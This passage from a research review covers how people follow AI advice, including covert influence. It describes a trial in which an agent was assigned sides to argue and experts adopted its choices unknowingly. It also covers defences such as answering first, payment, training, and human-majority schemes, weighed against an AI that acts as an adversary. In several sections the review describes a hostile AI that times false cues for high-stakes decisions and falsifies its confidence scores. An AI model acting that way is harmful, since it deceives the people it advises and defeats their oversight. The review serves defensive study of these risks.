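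Some participants described pressure. One, who judged dating profiles with three AIs, felt obliged to go along with the majority, and another felt pressured by the repetition of similar opinions. Tsuchiya and Baba found that people who reported more pressure switched significantly more often in one of the nine combinations of task and panel size. One significant result in nine tests is not very surprising.

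A better way to separate the two kinds of conformity would be to tell people that all three AIs are copies of the same program. Agreement among copies adds no evidence beyond a single opinion, so a unanimous panel should lose its extra influence if people were treating agreement as evidence. If the extra influence remained, people would be responding to pressure or failing to discount repetition. An adversary could benefit whether or not it remained, because people rarely know whether several agents are independent.

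### Influence that people do not notice

People cannot correct for an influence they do not notice. *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, published in October 2026 by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin of the AI company Anthropic, shows how large such an influence can be. In their trial, 50 professionals who estimate causes from data evaluated an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative. They worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming agent, and had to recommend whether to expand the programme or end it.

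*AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists four choices in the analysis, each with two defensible options: whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost, which of two statistical comparisons to use, whether to cover all farms or only those enrolled, and whether to weight the results by production or count each farm equally. For each participant and each choice, a virtual coin toss decided which option the agent would favour, and participants did not know this. The researchers had instructed the agent to argue honestly, leave the data alone and change its view if the data clearly contradicted it.

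Participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time. Without any influence, the figure would have been 50%, because the coin would have matched their preference half the time. Put another way, an option was 72 percentage points more likely to win when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured its rival. For the final recommendation, the corresponding effect was 17 points and not statistically significant, but the agent's leanings on the four earlier choices were enough to predict 82% of the recommendations. (Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time.)

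When participants explained their choices afterwards, about 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), an article on KIberblick, a German website about AI, reports that no participant suspected the agent had been assigned a side, and that those who had followed it every time were as confident in their recommendation as the rest.

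This is not an example of people following an AI that they distrust. Nobody had warned the participants, the agent did not deceive them about the data, and they had about an hour. Following it was also not a mistake, because both options were defensible.

The analysts also had good reason to listen to the agent. *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, states that 55% of analyses done without the agent had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. The median time was 90 minutes without the agent and 65 minutes with it. When an assistant prevents most serious errors, analysts have reason to consider its advice on matters of judgement too, but being good at code does not make its preferred measure of farm productivity better than theirs.

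Participants' failure to mention the agent also has more than one possible explanation. They had to justify their choices, and someone justifying a statistical method will normally talk about the method. A person convinced by a colleague's argument would repeat it without necessarily hiding or forgetting its source. Herdagdelen and colleagues leave open whether participants were persuaded or just went along. Participants also remembered most of their decisions accurately, so they had not lost track of what they had done. Turner concludes more modestly that asking people how much they relied on an AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence.

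In many decisions, participants may have had no prior view for the agent to override. KIberblick reports that the agent stated its preference before the participant had taken a position in 77% of decisions, and that in 39% the participant neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. It therefore attributes the result to anchoring. But the agent also influenced participants who had already taken a side. When it disagreed with them, they switched 60% of the time and were 53 percentage points more likely to switch than when it agreed.

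凤凰网 reports that in a trial with 50 people, neither research experience, education, self-rated expertise nor trust in AI reliably reduced the agent's influence, though a trial that small could detect only large differences. Expertise did seem to matter in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026), in which twenty professionals thought aloud while using an AI agent for a data-science hiring test. Those who delegated more completed more of the test but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions, and the experts more often held back to break the task down and examine the agent's work. The two results may be compatible, because an expert can recognise an invalid solution, but the farming task in the first trial had none.

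The Transmitter mentions that the six most skilled of 50 professional mammogram readers became worse at detecting difficult cancers when they used an automated aid. If researchers chose those six by their scores without the aid, some of the decline was to be expected, because people who score highest on one test usually do a little worse on the next.

The house-price experiment provides the best argument against the idea that people follow an AI agent because they have poor insight into its influence. The listed price moved students and estate agents equally, although the students admitted its influence and the estate agents largely denied it, crediting their professional judgement. Insight evidently did not help the students resist, so a lack of insight may accompany the influence without causing it. To test this in the farming task, an experimenter could ask participants what they would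 have chosen if the AI agent had argued for the other side, then compare their answers with the choices of participants for whom it did. If people who judged the AI agent's influence accurately followed it as often as those who misjudged it, poor insight would explain how people account for their decisions but not why they follow the AI agent.

### Which explanations depend on haste

People may run out of time to override a false cue, but this is the only explanation that depends on a deadline. The others apply even when people are not rushed. Tsuchiya and Baba's participants spent about a minute on each case, the trivia teams discussed every question, and the analysts in the farming task had long enough to reconsider each choice several times.

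A deadline can still change how strongly the other explanations apply. If an AI is right 70% of the time and a person working alone is right 75% of the time, the person is right in 56% of their disagreements and should ignore the AI. If a deadline lowers the person's accuracy to 65%, the AI is right in 56% of disagreements, and the person should follow it. Haste can therefore make it reasonable to follow an AI that the person was right to ignore before, even if neither the AI nor the person's opinion of it has changed.

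Time pressure should make people anchor more on an AI's advice only when they see the advice before answering, as did the people whom time pressure affected most in Swaroop and colleagues' puzzles. People who have already answered can anchor on their own answer instead. Earned trust builds over many decisions, and it depends more on whether people discover the AI's errors than on how quickly they make each decision. People too rushed to check will catch fewer false cues, so they could keep trusting the AI for longer, at least where nobody reveals the correct answers afterwards. No experiment described here has tested whether they do.

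Time pressure could make agreement among several AIs either more or less influential, depending on how they present their advice. A person can read three matching marks on an object almost as quickly as one, but someone with two seconds to decide would not finish reading even one written explanation.

Researchers could test why hurried people follow a false cue by letting them change their answer after the deadline, without showing the object or the cue again. People who had run out of time to override the cue should often correct themselves, while those who had judged the AI more likely to be right than they were would have no reason to.

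## What protects people better than a warning alone?

A warning doesn't change the false cue, the evidence, or the time people have to decide. It can still help, as it did in two of the three experiments by Vicente and Matute. Other measures change the point at which people see the AI's answer, the consequences they face for a mistake, or what they know about the AI's record.

A measure that made people ignore the AI would eliminate the harm from its false cues, so that harm alone is a poor guide to how well a measure works. It also matters how much people lose by rejecting correct advice, how much time the measure adds, and whether it works under a deadline, which researchers have seldom tested.

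### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

A cognitive forcing function is a design feature that interrupts quick acceptance of advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three of them on 199 people, who looked at photographs of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI gave wrong suggestions for a quarter of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation at once. The forcing functions made others answer first, wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or click a button to see it.

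| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | about 40% | 49% |
| Suggestion shown at once | about 72% | 8% |
| Forcing designs | about 67% | 27% |

*Share of choices that identified the right ingredient to remove. The column for correct suggestions is calculated from the overall averages of Buçinca and colleagues. People without the AI judged the same meals unaided.*

With the forcing designs, wrong suggestions lowered accuracy by 22 points instead of 41, but correct suggestions also raised it by about 5 points less. Overall accuracy was therefore almost the same, 57% with forcing and 56% without. On these figures, forcing improves overall accuracy only if more than about a fifth of the AI's suggestions are wrong.

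Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among the three designs, so the experiment does not show that answering first is better than waiting. People also tended to like and trust the AI less in the conditions where they best resisted its mistakes, so such designs could be hard to keep in use.

Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people in which three forcing designs did not reduce the bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. *Who Does What?* notes that some researchers have found that forcing can make automation bias worse.

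Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, tested the effect of answering first by itself. They asked 86 people whether two photographs showed the same man. The AI judged 37 of every 40 pairs correctly. In one condition, its verdict appeared with the faces. In another, people answered first, saw the verdict only if it contradicted them, and then answered again.

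When the AI was wrong, people's first answers were right 74% of the time. When the AI then contradicted their correct answers, they kept them in 84% of cases, so accuracy fell 12 points to about 62%. When the wrong verdict appeared with the faces, people were right about 72% of the time, only 2 or 3 points below those same first answers. Answering first helped slightly when the AI was right, raising accuracy from about 94% to 96%.

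Kokje and colleagues attribute the poor result of answering first to trials in which people made the same mistake as the AI, and so saw no contradiction that might have made them check. Without those trials, answering first does better. But excluding them removes people's own mistakes from only one condition, which makes the comparison unfair. People who expect a second chance may also take less care over their first answer. Since each person saw only three wrong verdicts per condition, the result casts doubt on answering first but doesn't prove that it does harm.

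In another of their experiments, 80 people could choose whether to see the verdict. They asked for it on 27% of trials and did no better overall than when it always appeared. They also followed it more often when they had asked for it. People ask for advice when they are unsure, which is also when a false cue can do the most damage.

Answering before seeing the AI's advice probably protects people only if they have good evidence for their answer. In the drone missions of Holbrook and colleagues, where people had only glimpsed the symbols, answering first did little to protect them. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports that pathology experts moved about halfway from their own estimates towards the AI's. Answering first may also reduce reliance without improving judgement. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) concludes from a risk-prediction task that answering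 first can improve people's use of an AI, but does not necessarily help them recognise when the AI is likely to do better than they would.

Swaroop and colleagues provide the best support for having people answer before they see the AI's recommendation when time is short. They tested this directly with puzzles about aliens, and hurried people who answered first followed fewer bad recommendations and scored no lower overall. However, the puzzles took far longer than a few seconds.

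Answering before seeing the AI's advice also takes time. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a trial with clinicians, cases took an average of 688 seconds when the clinician answered first and 631 seconds when the AI did. The difference was significant only after the researchers excluded six participants who had not followed the instructions, which raised the 688-second average to 723.

### Paying for accuracy

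People may follow an AI because checking takes effort and mistakes carry no penalty. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people in total. Three of the experiments tested the effect of payment. The researchers asked participants six questions about small details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and chose questions that their language model almost always got wrong. Participants could always answer "I don't know". In the paid groups, a correct answer earned 10 cents, a wrong one cost 10 cents, and "I don't know" cost nothing.

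| Experiment | False-cue cost, unpaid | False-cue cost, paid | "I don't know" with AI, paid | "I don't know" without AI, paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2: payment explained once | 18 points | 16 points | 2% | 21% |
| 3: reminder at every question | 17 points | 11 points | 8% | 41% |
| 4: AI's answer always shown | 20 points | 13 points | 7% | 39% |

*Calculated from the results of Marcoccia and colleagues. In experiments 2 and 3, people saw the AI's answer only if they asked for it.*

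Payment reduced the harm from false cues by about a third in the two experiments with constant reminders. In the third experiment, paid participants asked for the AI's answer on an average of 4.5 of the six questions, compared with 5.3 for unpaid participants. But payment did not restore people's willingness to say "I don't know", and this was expensive. Under the payment rule, anyone less than 50% sure should decline to answer. In the third experiment, paid participants with access to the AI would have lost about 36 cents each on average, compared with 3 cents for those without it.

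Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this cannot be sensible delegation, because the advice was usually wrong. But someone who expects a chatbot to know about films still has a reason to use its answer. The results show that small payments make people more careful, but they don't show why so much of the effect remained.

If payment makes people consult the AI less, they will miss some correct answers when its advice is good. The experiments also could not measure this loss. None of the five experiments had a deadline, but Marcoccia and colleagues cite research by Shaw and Nave in which people who consulted an erring AI became less accurate and more confident. Neither incentives nor time pressure eliminated this pattern, though incentives could still have reduced it.

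Haduong and Smith's study of hotel reviews was less encouraging. The threat of losing money made people slower but did not protect those who read ChatGPT's explanations. This may be because they had less knowledge of their own to rely on. Someone who has seen a film may remember the uniform, but almost nobody can spot a fake review. Extra effort helps little if people use it to study a persuasive argument for the wrong answer.

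### Practice and feedback

If people follow false cues because they have rarely seen an AI fail, practice with its errors should help. None of the experiments described here compares people who practised on false cues with people who did not, but the closest evidence shows that practising only on true cues is dangerous.

Fysh and Bindemann (2018), in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, had people compare pairs of faces already labelled "same", "different" or "unresolved". Three-quarters of the "same" and "different" labels were right. Thirty students read that they should ignore the labels because some were wrong. In a second experiment, another 30 read that some labels were wrong and that they should check each pair carefully.

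| Instruction and type of pair | Right label | "Unresolved" | Wrong label | False-cue cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the labels: same person | 81% | 76% | 72% | 4 points |
| Ignore the labels: different people | 69% | 63% | 61% | 2 points |
| Check each pair: same person | 85% | 74% | 66% | 8 points |
| Check each pair: different people | 70% | 69% | 48% | 21 points |

*Accuracy in the first two experiments by Fysh and Bindemann, with "unresolved" pairs as the baseline.*

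Telling people to ignore the labels seems to have worked better than telling them to check them, and people still got some benefit from correct labels. But the two instructions were tested in separate experiments, and the difference in accuracy with wrong labels was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

In the third experiment, people again had to check each pair, but every label was right in the first two blocks, and in the first block people also learned after each answer whether they had been correct. In the last block, some labels were wrong. Accuracy was 25 points lower with wrong labels than with right ones for pairs showing the same person, and 39 points lower for pairs showing different people. In the second experiment, the gaps were 18 and 22 points.

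Fysh and Bindemann conclude that feedback increased people's reliance on the labels, but they added feedback and removed the wrong labels at the same time, so either change could be responsible. The 39-point gap is also very uncertain, because each person saw only one mislabeled pair of different people in that block. Still, training people only on an AI's successes is risky when the AI may later act against them.

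Training should probably include false cues and reveal them afterwards. Training adds no time to the decision itself, but random errors in training would teach people how often an AI fails, not how an adversary chooses when to mislead them. Feedback during the task has a similar limit. In the trivia game studied by Musaffar and colleagues, players saw the correct answer after every round, yet their trust fell only after the assistant had made them lose points. In many real tasks, nobody knows the correct answer in time to give feedback.

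### Showing how reliable the AI is

One possible protection in fast decisions is to show people the AI's accuracy, which takes little time to read. In *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026), 94 students compared faces with help from what they thought were different AIs. The screen gave the AI's accuracy as 95%, 70% or unknown, but the students were always using the same system, which was right about 93% of the time.

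The stated figure did not significantly affect people's accuracy, whether the AI was right or wrong. People saw only three or four wrong verdicts at each stated level, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. Even people who believe and use such a figure can't tell from it which verdicts are wrong.

A display that changes from case to case could provide that hint. In another experiment in the same paper, 75 people sometimes saw a score for how similar the AI judged the two faces to be, along with its verdict. The score raised accuracy by 1.13 points overall, but the gain came from cases where the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, accuracy was slightly but not significantly lower with the score. The scores for wrong verdicts were mostly close to the cut-off between "match" and "mismatch", a sign that the verdict was doubtful. People apparently did not use this sign, and the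 scores made them more certain of their answers.

Showing an AI's uncertainty can also do harm. *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making* reports that pharmacists who saw the AI's uncertainty were more likely than those who saw only its verdict or worked alone to reject correctly filled medication that the AI had suggested accepting.

Explanations have a similar problem. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the task alone. Few explanations could meet that condition when the task takes two seconds. These experiments all used displays that nobody was trying to falsify, but an attacker who controls the AI's verdict may also control its confidence score and explanation.

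### When there are only one or two seconds

Measures that depend on reflection need time before or after the cue appears. The 30-second wait in the meal experiment was twelve times as long as the 2.5 seconds that Baker and colleagues gave their drone operators for the whole decision. Even the well-practised participants in Strickland and colleagues' aircraft task needed almost half a second more to reject false advice.

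Work by Rastogi and colleagues, cited in *Bias in the Loop* (2025), shows that people anchor more on an AI's answer when they have less time. Experiments of this kind usually allow much more than two seconds. In *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020), for example, the limits ranged from 10 to 25 seconds. The claim that reflective measures fail at one or two seconds is therefore an inference from studies with longer limits, though a fairly safe one.

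Answering first might still protect people at that speed, because they would have little time to change their answer. If an operator spends 1.5 of the 2.5 seconds on a first answer, one second remains to read the cue, notice a conflict, reconsider and press another key. Cao and colleagues found that people with less time to reconsider followed the AI less, so the operator would probably keep the first answer. The AI's cues would then have little effect, whether true or false, and switching it off would be simpler.

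A designer can instead delay the AI's advice, so that people begin to judge the object before the advice appears. This is the only measure here that has been tested directly in decisions of a few seconds, in the second drone study. However, the two AIs in that study also differed in accuracy, so the case for delay is still partly an inference. A delay also leaves people less time to use correct advice.

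Removing the AI's cues prevents the harm from false cues but also loses the benefit of true ones, so whether it is worthwhile depends on the share that are false. In the aircraft task, true advice raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points and false advice lowered it by 16. If those effects stayed the same, the aid would do more harm than good once more than about 24% of its advice was false (5/21). In the task, 10% was false, so removing the aid would have made people slightly less accurate. However, this calculation counts all mistakes as equally serious, and an adversary would save its false cues for the decisions that matter most. A designer might therefore withhold the AI's verdict only on those decisions.

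The last option is to give the decision to someone who has not seen the cue. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) analysed a scheme in which a person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer decides. When applied to ten existing datasets with more than 41,000 human judgements, this scheme was 4.45 points more accurate than giving people the AI's advice.

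This scheme works badly against an adversary. It stops the AI from influencing anyone's judgement, but the AI's answer still counts towards the final decision. When the AI was wrong, the scheme was 11.9 points less accurate than people with advice and 17.2 points less accurate than people working alone.

Suppose each person is right with probability *p* and their mistakes are independent. When the AI is right, the scheme fails only if both people are wrong, so its accuracy is 1 − (1 − *p*)². When the AI is wrong, both people have to be right, so its accuracy is *p*². With *p* at 75%, the accuracies are 94% and 56%. Compared with one person alone, the scheme gains *p*(1 − *p*) when the AI is right and loses the same amount when it is wrong, so it does better only if the AI is right more than half the time. The AIs in Berger and colleagues' study were right 77% of the time, but an adversary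 can choose to be wrong whenever it matters.

If the AI may be hostile, it is safer to exclude its answer and use the majority judgment of people who have not seen it. Three such people, each right 75% of the time, would produce a correct majority about 84% of the time if their mistakes were independent. In a fast task, there is no time to call a second person after a disagreement, so all three would have to judge every object at once, which requires more staff but not more time. The AI's answer could still serve as an alarm, because repeated disagreement with people who never see its cues would suggest that something is wrong with it. This proposal is an inference from the arithmetic and from Berger and colleagues' simulations, none of which involved a deadline or an adversary. The brain-signal voting in the drone studies would need fewer people, but the evidence for it is too uncertain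 to rely on.
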